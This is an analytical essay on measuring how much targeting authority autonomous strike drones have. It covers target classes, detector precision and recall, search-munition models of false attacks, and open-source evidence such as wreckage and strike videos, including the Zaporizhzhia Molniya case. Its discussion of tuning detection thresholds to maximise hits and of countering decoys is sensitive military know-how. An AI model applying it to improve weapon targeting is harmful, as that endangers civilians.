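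The entry for people records whether someone on foot can be the target. It does not cover the driver of a targeted truck, who may also die in the attack. UNITED24 Media (2026), relaying the British broadcaster BFBS Forces News, reports that Ukrainian drones can lock onto "vehicles or personnel", but this does not prove that the software has a class for people, because a lock works on anything an operator marks.

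A condition narrows a target class usefully only if it relates to what makes the object a military target. An air-defence radar has to transmit to find aircraft, so a drone that attacks only transmitting radars tends to hit those in use. Movement, however, doesn't show that a person is a military target. In RIA Novosti's *Боец рассказал, как встретил украинский дрон с ИИ* (2026), a Russian marine says that a Ukrainian quadcopter with thermal guidance hovered 30 to 50 metres from him while he stood still and aimed a gun at it, then attacked people who were moving in the bushes. This is one soldier's account, published by a state news agency, and an operator could have chosen the group. If software did make the choice, it passed over an armed man because he stood still, and the same condition would have exposed a civilian running for cover to attack.

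An authority profile could therefore describe the range as "trucks, military and civilian; 30 percent of objects on a mixed supply road; no people on foot; mostly civilian; parked or moving". This description is clumsier than a number, but two analysts could check it against the same pictures.

### Missed targets and false targets

A detector can err by missing a member of the class or by marking a false target, which is something outside the class. Raising the threshold reduces false targets and increases misses. The next table uses invented but plausible results for the same 100 objects.

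| Object | Present | Marked as "military truck", threshold 0.5 | Marked as "military truck", threshold 0.8 | Marked as "truck", threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 10 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Civilian trucks | 20 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
| Cars | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrecks and debris | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 7 | 30 |
| Precision | – | 47% | 71% | 90% |
| Recall | – | 80% | 50% | 90% |

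Engineers summarise such results with two fractions:

precision = class members marked ÷ everything marked

recall = class members marked ÷ class members present

For the class "military truck", raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces false targets from nine to two but increases missed military trucks from two to five. An army that has many cheap drones and worries little about mistakes will prefer the lower threshold.

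In the last column, the developer broadens the class to "truck". Precision and recall both rise to 90 percent, because telling trucks from cars is easier than telling one truck from another. Yet 19 of the 30 marked objects are now civilian vehicles, compared with 7 of 17 before. Civilian trucks, which counted as false targets under the narrow class, now count as correct detections, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise better accuracy for a drone that endangers more civilians.

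Precision also depends on where the drone searches. At the higher threshold, the detector marks half of the military trucks and one in twenty of the civilian trucks and wrecks. On a road with 1 military truck, 40 civilian trucks and 20 wrecks, it would mark an average of 0.5 military trucks, 2 civilian trucks and 1 wreck. Its precision would fall from 71 to 14 percent with the same software.

The table counts each object once, although a drone's camera records it in many frames. An object that stays in view for eight seconds appears in 80 frames if the software examines ten a second. If each frame independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm per object is about 8 percent, and about seven of the 90 objects that are not military trucks would pass the threshold at some point. Real frames are not independent, because an object that looks like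 a truck in one frame usually looks like one in the next. Developers can require several detections in a row before an attack, which removes brief errors but makes the drone miss more targets.

### Measured accuracy on drone images

Shuvo and colleagues trained and tested the same small network on four altered versions of their images. Precision ranged from 62 to 75 percent and recall from 56 to 67 percent. Both were lowest on the version with mild fog, blur and contrast changes. The "thermal" and "night vision" versions were recoloured ordinary pictures, so those results don't show how the network would perform with a real thermal camera.

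These percentages do not predict how well a military drone would perform. A detector trained on Ukraine's 5 million frames should be better than one trained on 1,700 images. Some of the errors would also make no difference to civilians, since labelling a tank as artillery lowers precision too. But the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and showed military scenes. On a road full of civilian traffic, a detector would have many more chances to mistake something for a target.

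*UAVD-Mamba* (2025), which proposes a new vehicle detector, gives separate results for five kinds of civilian vehicle in a dataset with more than 950,000 labels. It measures average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and is 100 for a perfect detector. A standard detector of the same family as the one Shuvo and colleagues used scored 96.4 for cars and 95.0 for buses in colour images, but only 74.4 for trucks, 56.3 for vans and 54.2 for freight cars, a separate class of goods vehicle. Some classes may have had fewer training examples, but much of the gap is likely due to vehicles of different classes looking alike. A military truck and a haulier's truck of the same make can look more alike than a van and a car, so telling military from civilian vehicles, the distinction that matters most for civilians, is probably among the hardest tasks for the software.

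Distance makes the task harder still. In VisDrone, 68 percent of labelled objects occupy less than 32 by 32 pixels. In the lock-distance example, a truck at 500 metres covers four pixels, which is hardly enough to tell whose truck it is.

### Recognition in the field

The best-known recognition failure involves Russia's Lancet-3, a loitering munition first used with image recognition in the second half of 2023. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), combat footage published in late January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

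The video does not show the cause. The software may have misclassified the debris, scoring it as a better example of a vehicle than the vehicle itself. It may also have followed a patch of pixels that slipped from the vehicle to the debris, which can happen even to a drone with no target classes. The institute mentions reported glitches in the lock-on mode, which fit the second explanation slightly better. Other footage suggests that Lancets hit artillery and rocket launchers, but the institute found none that went after camouflaged targets. Such videos cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many attacks went unpublished.

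More than a year later, in May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such systems for almost two years still called the technology "raw". He said the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS, drawing on interviews with other manufacturers and officers, gave an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. Different cameras could explain the gap, as could companies' optimism about their own products.

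VPK.name's *«Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ»* (2026), a Russian repost that paraphrases Forces News, says that modern networks can recognise equipment under nets or partly hidden in bushes. The claim is third-hand and comes without test results. A year earlier, CSIS had made a similar claim that software can counter decoys and camouflage, but it also listed both among the most pressing problems for automatic recognition.

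*Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) relays an example the ministry gave in June 2026 of an attack on an air-defence position, in which the software identifies the launcher or radar, marks it as the target and steers the dive. The ministry added that neural networks distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and engine heat. The method is plausible, but each clue can mislead. For example, a truck parked overnight has a cold engine, and a cheap heater can warm an inflatable tank. The ministry gave no figures for how often the method works.

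Russian forces have begun to paint vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse the software, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. This suggests that they take the software's ability to recognise targets seriously, but not that it is accurate. The stripes may work only briefly, because once developers have labelled enough pictures of striped trucks, the pattern could make military trucks easier to distinguish from civilian ones.

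According to the ministry's August statement, its Avengers software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in video streams on a Ukrainian command system. This figure measures recall, which would be 100 percent for software that marked every object on the screen. Nobody can calculate the software's precision without the number of false targets. People also check Avengers' results. UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that AI saves up to 90%* (2026) reports that such tools cut most of the time analysts spend looking for signs of the enemy, while a human decides on the strike. An analyst loses only a few seconds to a false target, but a drone with no link can attack it.

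### Whether recognition reduces harm

Supporters of onboard recognition compare it with weapons that fly to coordinates. A drone sent to the place where a scout saw a military truck will hit whatever is there when it arrives, even if it is a family's car. A drone that accepts only military trucks may find no target and not attack. The Harpy can similarly abort its attack if a radar stops transmitting. For a given place and time, adding a reliable recognition test can only reduce the number of attacks, by rejecting false targets.

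A target class describes the target but not the people near it, so the detector can correctly identify a truck while children walk past it. An operator with a working link could call off the strike, and software could in principle do something similar by refusing to attack whenever it detects a person within the warhead's range. But software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, so the driver or a soldier beside the truck would also trigger the refusal, and few commanders would accept a drone that any crew could stop by stepping outside. With a recall of two-thirds for people, the software would also miss a lone bystander one time in three.

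Both sides are right about the cases they describe, and they disagree largely about what the army would do without recognition. If it would otherwise fire at old coordinates, recognition probably saves lives. If it would otherwise use a piloted drone with live video, the pilot can recognise the truck and also see the children, so leaving the choice to software removes a safeguard.

Without machine recognition, the army might also not attack at all. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports expert accounts of Hornet drones that fly towards a rough target area over 100 miles away and then find military targets themselves. Recent attacks there have hit supply vehicles. Coordinates are of little use against a truck that keeps moving, and a pilot may have no link at that distance. Recognition therefore allows attacks that could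 not otherwise have taken place, on roads that civilians may also use. One of the experts, Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, says that the Hornet's developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. This should help it recognise a missile launcher, but it helps less with a supply truck of a model that civilians also drive. However good the training is, it does not enable the drone to identify the people in nearby cars.

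## Combining the four measurements

The next table gives the authority profiles of four invented drones, using the settings their crews chose.

| | Follows a lock | Hunts military trucks | Hunts all trucks | Hunts radars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised time | Up to 50 s | Up to 30 min | Up to 40 min | Up to 2 h |
| Search area | None | 20 km² | 20 km² | 400 km² |
| Search duration | 0 | 30 min | 40 min | 90 min |
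| Target classes | None | Military trucks | Trucks, military and civilian | Air-defence radars that are transmitting |

A minister defending the purchase of one of these drones, or a journalist short of space, would prefer a single number, but drones can sometimes be ranked without one.

### Ranking two drones

One drone clearly has more authority than another if it matches or exceeds the other on all four measurements and exceeds it on at least one. A drone exceeds another on target classes if its list includes every class on the other's list and at least one more. By this rule, the all-truck hunter ranks above the military-truck hunter because it may search the same area for longer and may also attack civilian trucks. Both rank above the drone that follows a lock.

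The rule cannot rank the drone that targets all trucks against the drone that targets radars. The radar drone flies unsupervised for three times as long and searches twenty times the area, but neither drone's list of target classes includes the other's. A truck driver passing through the search area is in far more danger from the truck drone.

The rule can fail even when drones have identical target lists. One drone might search an area for 20 minutes, supervised until the last two seconds, while another searches the same area for two minutes with no link. The first has ten times the search duration, but the second has sixty times the unsupervised time.

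If the four measurements varied independently and never tied, each drone in a pair would have a 1/16 chance of being wider on all four, so the rule could rank only one pair in eight. Long searches tend to go with large areas and long unsupervised flights, so the rule should work more often than that. But it can't rank a new software version against the old one if the update adds ten minutes of search and removes a target class. Calling the new version more or less autonomous requires a judgment about which change matters more.

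Missing values do not always prevent a ranking. If one drone's design limits its search to 5 minutes and someone has filmed another searching for 12 minutes, the second drone must have the higher design limit, even if nobody outside its manufacturer knows the exact limit.

### What a single number would hide

Multiplying the four measurements together would give any drone that follows a lock a score of zero, whether it flies unsupervised for 2 seconds or 100, because its search area is zero. TFL-1, Underdog and Bumblebee would all get the same score.

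Adding one to every value before multiplying removes the zeros but makes the ranking depend on the units. For example, a score could combine only search duration and search area for two drones, one that searches 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes and one that searches 6 square kilometres for 2 minutes. In minutes and square kilometres, the scores are 11 × 2 = 22 and 3 × 7 = 21, so the first drone ranks higher. If area is measured in hectares instead, the scores are 11 × 101 = 1,111 and 3 × 601 = 1,803, and the ranking reverses.

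A weighted sum needs a rate of exchange, such as how many minutes of search are worth one square kilometre. If an analyst tries to avoid choosing one by dividing each value by the largest in the group, the ranking of two drones can depend on which others are in the group. Suppose drone A may search 5 square kilometres for 30 minutes and drone B 20 square kilometres for 10 minutes. A scores 5/20 + 30/30 = 1.25, and B scores 20/20 + 10/30 = 1.33. Adding the radar hunter, with its 400 square kilometres and 90 minutes, lowers A's score to 0.35 and B's to 0.16, so A now ranks above B.

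There is still a case for an index. Anyone who buys one drone instead of another, or decides which projects need senior approval, has weighed the measurements against each other, and an index puts those weights on paper, where other people can criticise them. An index can also suit a narrow purpose. Cheney and King used separate measures of autonomy for their simulated search aircraft (responsiveness, robustness and perception accuracy). They combined several results only to find the configuration that did best on area searched, targets detected and perception accuracy for a given density of targets. That helps a designer tune one system, but it would not help a diplomat find out which of two drones leaves more to software.

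### The chance of a false attack

Search area, search duration and target classes together affect how likely the drone is to attack something its crew did not want to hit, and this combined effect can be calculated. U.S. Air Force engineers studied it in the early 2000s, when American military laboratories were developing wide-area search munitions, expendable aircraft meant to search for, recognise and attack targets by themselves. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) set out the basic equations. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) extended Jacques and Pachter's 2004 version of them to conditions that change during the flight.

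Such a munition destroys itself with its first attack. A false target therefore costs the crew twice, because the munition hits the wrong object and can no longer hit the right one. Two rates describe the search:

T = wanted targets per km² × chance that the software accepts one

F = unwanted objects per km² that could fool it × chance that it accepts one

Suppose the crew wants to hit military trucks, there is one for every 10 square kilometres, and the software accepts 80 percent of those the drone passes. T is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 attacks per square kilometre. One of Jacques's examples uses the same figures. Suppose also that there is one civilian truck for every 4 square kilometres and the software mistakes 16 percent of them for military trucks. F is then 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. These inputs do not describe any real drone.

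To get from the rates to a probability, cut the drone's path into small pieces, as in the random-search formula. In a piece that sweeps an area s, the drone makes a true attack with a chance of T × s and a false one with a chance of F × s, provided that it has not attacked already. The chance that it is still flying after sweeping an area a is exp(−(T + F) × a). Adding up the false attacks over all the pieces gives:

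chance of a false attack = F ÷ (T + F) × (1 − exp(−(T + F) × a))

The part in the last brackets is the chance that the drone attacks anything, and F ÷ (T + F) is the share of attacks that are false. For 3 square kilometres, the chance of a false attack is one-third of 30 percent, or 10 percent. For 12 square kilometres, it is one-third of 76 percent, or 25 percent. The camera drone from the earlier examples would sweep these areas in 10 and 40 minutes.

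Now the crew widens the target class from military trucks to all trucks. The software accepts 80 percent of the civilian trucks too, so F rises to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. F still includes civilian trucks because the crew wants military ones, even though the permitted class now covers both. Jacques likewise includes unwanted targets in the density of false targets.

| Permitted class | Area swept | Attack on an unwanted object | Attack on a military truck | No attack |
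|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 3 km² | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Military trucks | 12 km² | 25% | 51% | 24% |
| All trucks | 3 km² | 41% | 16% | 43% |
| All trucks | 12 km² | 69% | 28% | 3% |

Over a search area of 12 square kilometres, the broader class nearly halves the chance of hitting a military truck, because the drone usually uses its warhead on a civilian truck first. Searching a larger area raises the chance of both kinds of attack but does not change the ratio between them. Limiting time or area therefore reduces the number of false attacks per flight, but reducing the share of attacks that are false requires a narrower class, better software or a different place.

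In the model, the search area sets the maximum area the drone can sweep, because the formula assumes that the drone always sweeps new ground. A drone confined to 6 square kilometres cannot sweep 12 without repeating itself. The model omits unsupervised time because it assumes that nobody is watching. If a supervisor with a working link called off nine in ten false attacks, and the drone then resumed its search, F would fall from 0.04 to 0.004 and the chance of a false attack over 12 square kilometres would fall from 25 to 3 percent.

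The result is not an index of machine authority. A drone that only follows a lock does not search, so a is zero and the formula puts its chance of a false attack at zero, even though it can still hit the wrong vehicle if its lock slips.

### How choosy the software should be

Kish and colleagues used the model to find the best threshold for the software. In one example, with ten false targets for every real one, the munition is most likely to hit a real target if the software accepts only 51 percent of the real targets it sees. It then hits a real target 79 percent of the time and a false one 16 percent of the time. By their formula, a looser threshold that accepted 90 percent of real targets would lower the chance of hitting a real target to 52 percent and raise the chance of hitting a false one to 48 percent.

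A commander who cares only about hits therefore has a reason to avoid a very loose threshold. Tightening the threshold past the setting that maximizes the chance of a hit protects bystanders but lowers that chance, only slightly at first. In the same example, capping the chance of a false attack at 10 percent reduces the chance of a hit from 79 to 71 percent.

The threshold can change during the flight. If there is no limit on false attacks and false targets are evenly spread, the best strategy is to accept less certain targets as time passes, since an unused warhead is worthless at the end. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. The last minutes of such a search would be the most dangerous for anyone on the ground. Yet in the two examples with evenly spread objects, changing the threshold in flight improved the chance of a hit by less than 4 percent, so an army would lose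 little by keeping it fixed.

Another of their examples shows that too large a search area can hurt the attacker. The crew knows roughly where a single target is, but lets the munition search a circle whose radius is ten times the standard error of that position. With a fixed threshold and the chance of a false attack capped at 20 percent, the munition hits its target only 6 percent of the time. The threshold has to be very strict because the outer ground contains many false targets and almost certainly not the real one. By the same formula, a circle with a fifth of that radius would give a 54 percent chance of a hit and a 19 percent chance of a false attack.

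Several of the model's assumptions do not hold on real roads. The model scatters false targets at random, at the same average density everywhere in these examples, while real trucks travel in convoys and keep to roads. It assumes that objects stand still. It also treats encounters as independent, although software that misclassifies one tractor would probably misclassify the next. Kish and colleagues expected to take the densities from intelligence about enemy forces and the software's performance from its specifications, but a list of enemy units does not include farmers' lorries.

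The percentages are therefore better for comparing two settings than for predicting what a drone will do. Jacques says any serious analysis should repeat the calculation with different values of F, which earlier studies found to be the most important factor in the success of these munitions.

### A town and the open sea

F includes the density of vehicles and people, so the model accommodates the possible objection that the place matters more than the drone. Jacques gives the examples of a Scud missile launcher in a desert and a command van near a highway intersection. The same munition would make far fewer false attacks when searching for the launcher, because little else in a desert looks like one.

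The next table compares a short search in a town with a long one at sea. The values are again invented.

| | Search for a military truck in a town | Search for a warship at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Area swept | 0.5 km² | 100 km² |
| Civilian vehicles or vessels per km² | 200 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the software accepts one | 0.5% | 1% |
| F per km² | 1 | 0.0005 |
| T per km² | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Chance of a false attack | 39% | 5% |

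A false attack is about eight times as likely in the town as at sea, even though the drone at sea searches 200 times as much area and its software errs twice as often on each civilian object. Ranking the two missions by search area alone would wrongly rate the sea mission as more dangerous.

The critics are right about how much the place matters. But a crew can choose the search area, the time and the target class, while it cannot reduce the traffic in a town. Anyone judging a mission by its authority profile therefore also needs a description of the place.

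Density also changes during the search. Suppose the military-truck hunter sweeps its first 6 square kilometres before dawn, with an F of 0.04, and the next 6 after morning traffic begins, with an F of 0.4. The chance of a false attack over the whole flight is then 55 percent instead of 25 percent.

People enter F directly if the target classes include people, or if the software can mistake a group of people for something else. The model leaves out people near a correctly chosen target. If everyone in a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre were outdoors and evenly spread, a warhead that endangers everyone within 10 metres would have between one and two people in range on average. At sea, probably only the target's crew would be in range.

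### More attacks and more drones

The formula allows one attack per flight, but a drone that drops several bombs can make more than one mistake. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, extended the model to vehicles with one warhead, a fixed number or an unlimited supply. For vehicles with several warheads, a planner has to decide how many false attacks are too many, and can then use the model to calculate the chance of at least that many.

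With an unlimited supply, the average number of false attacks is F × a. Over 12 square kilometres, the military-truck hunter would average 0.48 false attacks and the all-truck hunter 2.4. The chance of at least two false attacks would be 8 percent for the military-truck hunter and 69 percent for the all-truck hunter.

Launching many single-use drones together has a similar effect. If ten drones hunting military trucks each searched a separate 12 square kilometres, together they would make an average of about 2.5 false attacks, and the chance of at least one would be 95 percent. But each drone's authority profile would be the same as if it had flown alone. The profile therefore needs a fifth entry for the number of attacks each drone can make and the number of drones launched under the same settings, such as "ten drones, one attack each".

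Mistakes by drones that search the same ground are correlated. Jacques imagines three kinds of non-target, which the software mistakes for targets 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time and which make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of the objects. The average chance of a mistake is 10 percent. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the object probably belongs to a kind that is easy to mistake, and the chance that another munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5 percent. The same debris could therefore attract several drones.

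Flying together can also reduce false attacks if one drone has to confirm what another has found. Suppose two military-truck hunters fly the same path and attack only when both accept an object, and their classifications are independent. T falls to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, and F to 0.25 × 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0064. Over 12 square kilometres, the chance of a false attack drops from 25 to 5 percent, while the chance of hitting a military truck stays at about half. However, the army has to use two drones instead of one.

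Jacques simulated such an arrangement with two munitions looking for a single target. When false attacks were frequent (0.05 per square kilometre) and warheads reliable, confirmation raised the success rate from 20 to 49 percent. When false attacks were rare (0.005 per square kilometre), confirmation lowered the rate slightly, from 72 to 70 percent, because the pair sometimes rejected the real target. His calculation assumed that the munitions judge each object independently, but two drones with the same software and the same view of a tractor may well make the same mistake. Approaching from different directions would reduce this risk.

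### Measuring autonomy from behaviour

An authority profile and the model both require knowledge of the drone's settings, but an enemy soldier or a reporter usually sees only how it flies. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) observes that existing measures of autonomy depend on inside knowledge, such as the system's goals, and proposes one based only on behaviour.

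The observer needs a table of how people carry out the same actions, such as the speed, duration and angle of a left turn. He writes down the drone's actions as one string and a human's as another, and calculates the edit distance between them, which in its simplest form is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. If a pilot would approach, circle, descend and dive, and the drone approaches, descends and dives, the distance is one. A larger distance indicates more autonomy. Pittman converts the score into a level from 1 to 5 on the scale for automated cars, and treats it as a minimum because the system may be capable of more than it showed.

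Pittman has not tested the proposed method, and it has gaps. It records only actions that appear in the human table, so it discards manoeuvres that no pilot would make, which ought to be the best evidence that a machine is flying. Edit distance also tends to grow with the length of the flight, yet the scores stop at 5.9, and Pittman does not explain how to convert distances into scores.

The measure would fit strike drones badly even if someone filled these gaps. A pilot and a search program may both circle over a road and then dive on a truck. The distance between their flights could be zero, which would put the drone at level 1 although its software chose the target. A beginner whose flying differs from the table would score as more autonomous than a program trained on recordings of good pilots. Machine authority depends on who chose the truck and whether anyone could have stopped the dive,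 which can't be determined from the flight path.

Pittman also reviews a 2021 measure by Meakin, which is the share of changes in the system's surroundings that occurred without an intervention by the supervisor. For a drone with no link to its supervisor, that share is 100 percent whether the software searches for two seconds or half an hour, so the measure, like a ladder of levels, cannot distinguish between these drones.

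Two works from 2026 leave the problem open. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) write that there is no universally accepted standard or benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous. They regard autonomy as a spectrum and want people to command military robots instead of controlling them closely. In the military tradition they draw on, a commander states the aim, sets limits and leaves the method to subordinates. A crew that programmes an area, a time and a target class does something similar, but the idea of command provides no measure of how much the crew has left to the drone. Lundgren and Wood also prefer a sliding scale of autonomy to a sharp line between automatic and autonomous machines, but each writer defines the levels, so two writers could place the same drone at different points.

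## Reading the values from open sources

No army publishes an authority profile, so outsiders have to piece one together from wreckage, strike videos, manufacturers' sheets, procurement listings, official statements and interviews. These sources occasionally give the value of a measurement, but more often they give only an upper or lower bound, or suggest that it is above zero. The table shows the most an analyst can expect to learn from each source.

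| Source | Unsupervised time | Search area | Search duration | Target classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wreckage, memory readable | Whole flight, if the drone had no way to receive commands | Value, if a boundary file survives | Value, if a settings file survives | Full list, if the model and its labels survive |
| Wreckage, memory unreadable | Whole flight, if the drone had no way to receive commands | Upper bound, from range | Upper bound, from the battery | Hint, from camera and processor |
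| Strike video | Upper bound, if an operator made the lock | Minimum, from landmarks | Minimum, if the software was searching | Hint, from labels and the object hit |
| Manufacturer's sheet | Upper bound, from lock distance | Upper bound, from range | Upper bound, from endurance | What the software detects |
| Procurement listing | Hint | Upper bound, if it gives a range | Upper bound, if it gives an endurance | Hint |
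| Official statement | Hint | Hint | Hint | Hint, sometimes a named class |
| Interview | Sometimes a value | Sometimes a value | Sometimes a value | Sometimes the permitted classes |

### Wreckage

A drone with no receiving antenna and no optical fibre cannot take an order to abort, so its whole flight is unsupervised. Investigators need a fairly intact airframe to establish this, because an explosion can tear antennas off and designers sometimes hide them inside a wing. They also have to tell a control antenna from one that only receives satellite navigation signals. Finding a control antenna proves only that a link was possible, and the link may have failed long before impact.

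A processor is weaker evidence, because a small computer that can run an image detector can also compare the ground with stored pictures or follow a target lock. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian investigators have found the same Nvidia module in four Russian weapon families, including the V2U loitering munition, an upgraded Shahed and a cruise missile. An analyst can't tell from the module which of these weapons chooses its own targets.

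A drone's battery and airframe give an upper bound on its range, but the bound can be too low, and one taken from a single wreck may not hold for the next version. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), written for the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, collects the findings of Russian specialists who have examined many remains of the American-made Hornet. They put its range at 130 to 145 kilometres, but Hornets have been recorded in use up to 160 kilometres behind the front.

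The drone's memory is more useful than the rest of the wreck. The model file holds the network that recognises objects, and so sets the design limit on target classes. The network may output only a number for each class, with the class names stored in a separate file. If that file is missing, an analyst can feed the network pictures of trucks and see which number it returns. A settings file could contain the mission setting, made up of the permitted classes, the confidence threshold, the boundary of the search area and a time limit. A flight log could show observed use, including when the search began and what the software accepted. Encryption can prevent analysts from reading any of these files.

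Wrecks are also an unrepresentative sample. The best-preserved are drones that failed to explode, and a model that recently received a faulty update may be over-represented among them.

### Strike video

In videos of Hornet attacks, the drone usually flies over an area, a red square appears around a truck, and the drone dives, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 text published by Modern Ghana. An analyst can count the frames between the square's appearance and the impact. At 25 frames a second, 150 frames last 6 seconds, which is an upper limit on unsupervised time only if an operator locked the drone onto the truck.

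Editing can distort even this simple count. Slowing the clip to half speed turns 6 seconds into 12, and a cut between the square and the dive shortens the interval by an unknown amount. As a rough check, the analyst can look at traffic, because trucks crawling along an open highway suggest slowed footage. To time a search, the analyst would need an uncut recording from the moment the crew switched the search on, but publicity clips usually begin much later.

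Armies also choose which strikes to publish. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day. Five hundred published videos would cover at most 5 percent of those Hornets, presumably from successful strikes.

A less obvious bias is that the strikes with the longest unsupervised time are the least likely to appear in published footage. An attacking drone normally sends video to its operator over a live connection, and a drone that attacks without one leaves no video of its own unless somebody recovers its memory. A second aircraft can film the strike, however. In an interview with the American defence site TWZ, an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov mentioned a video in which one fixed-wing drone watched the target while another hit it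 (Altman, 2026, *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*).

On-screen labels can hint at target classes. In a video accompanying Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets*, the label on a vehicle changes from "Manual" to "Unknown" to "Veh Arm" (vehicle armour) before the Hornet strikes. Forces News presents this as the software designating the target. But "Manual" could mean that an operator drew the box by hand and the software then tried to classify its contents. In that case, the drone followed a lock and its search duration was zero. The label shows that the software has a class for armoured vehicles, but not who ordered the attack.

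### Documents and statements

Manufacturers' sheets describe design limits, mostly those that matter to buyers, such as range and endurance. The Hornet's maker publishes no specifications at all. A sentence about what happens when the link fails would be more useful than most performance tables. The Latvian company Origin Robotics says that its interceptor, Blaze, destroys itself if it loses its connection and that a person has to confirm the attack, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, which cites a Business Insider article. If the description is accurate, Blaze has a search duration of zero and an unsupervised time near zero, consisting only of the delay before it reacts to the lost link.

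An analyst can learn more about spending than about machine authority from procurement listings. Forces News reports that the U.S. military awarded the Hornet's maker a $500 million contract in May 2026 for one-way attack, surveillance and interceptor drones. The contract shows that the army wants many of them. A tender would be more informative if it required, say, that operators be able to cancel a dive until two seconds before impact, but the delivered drone might not meet that requirement.

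Readers of official statements need to check what the speaker means by "autonomous". A source in Russia's security services told the state news agency Tass in September 2026 that most of the Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly autonomously on pre-programmed routes, while some of those sent against high-value objects are still under active control. This is evidence only of long unsupervised flight time, because following a stored route requires no choice of target. Rozouvan quotes the remark in an article about the Hornet's automatic targeting, where it could be misread as Russian confirmation of that capability.

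Interviews are the best source for mission settings because crews know what they allow the software to do, but crews also keep some information secret. The Azov officer would not name some of his communication systems and drones because Russia had not yet captured any, and said his side might discuss them once Russia had. Interviews about a drone can therefore become available at about the same time as its wreckage, and neither source will cover the newest drones.

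One person's testimony can also seem more reliable after other people repeat it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings near Bakhmut, although Kokhanovskyy was the only source for them.

### The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone that Russia mass-produces, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In August The New York Times reported that the drone had picked its final target on its own.

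Ukrainian officials and experts gave the newspaper the following account. The crew programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software was to find a propane tank and attack it. The drone flew in a group of about six. It failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The reporters could check part of this. Officials showed them the wreckage of two drones of this kind, and they photographed a small computer module in each, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news outlet in exile. The Insider, another independent Russian outlet, reports that Nvidia identified the modules from the photographs as its Jetson Orin. The module costs a few hundred dollars and is common in robotics. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot track products after their sale.

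The wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. What the reporters saw therefore establishes that at least two Molniyas carried a computer capable of running a detector. For the rest, readers depend on the Ukrainian side:

- Investigators said that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- Air-defence officials said that none of the drones in the group transmitted radio signals.
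- Experts said that the module was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, with which the drone could keep to its course.
- They also said that they had read the code and found the kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

It isn't entirely clear which drone the investigators examined. *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, an article by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, describes the analysed drone as surprisingly well preserved, which is odd for one that exploded with enough force to kill three people. Meduza mentions that some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, so the best evidence may come from those. Tom's Hardware writes that the modules came both from this attack and from intact test drones. Drones launched together probably carried the same software, but Russia had been testing the system over the city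 since May, and software versions are likely to differ during testing.

The missing antennas and the radio silence together suggest that the drones had no radio link. A silent drone might still have a receiver that listens for an order to abort, but the receiver would need an antenna. An antenna might have burnt off one wreck, but if the drones were sending back video, air-defence crews should have picked up signals from at least some of them. A fibre-optic drone would also be silent and need no antenna for its control link. The published accounts don't mention a fibre spool or a search for one, but a crew with a fibre link would have had little use for stored terrain images.

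It is harder to tell whether the software chose the target. A drone would need the same camera, Jetson Orin and pictures of the terrain to reach fixed coordinates without satellite navigation. If the crew had entered the coordinates of one particular tank, the drone would have flown the whole way unsupervised without searching for a target. Only the code could distinguish this explanation from the Ukrainian one, and none of the accounts reproduces the code. The point of impact does not help either, because the drone hit a wall, which was not on any target list.

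Ukrainian officials had an interest in showing that Russia lets machines kill civilians, and perhaps also in getting stricter controls on Western electronics. But people in Zaporizhzhia seem to believe the account. Tom's Hardware reports that they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This makes it less likely that officials invented the target class for the press, though they could still have misread the code.

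The profile of the flight has more gaps than figures.

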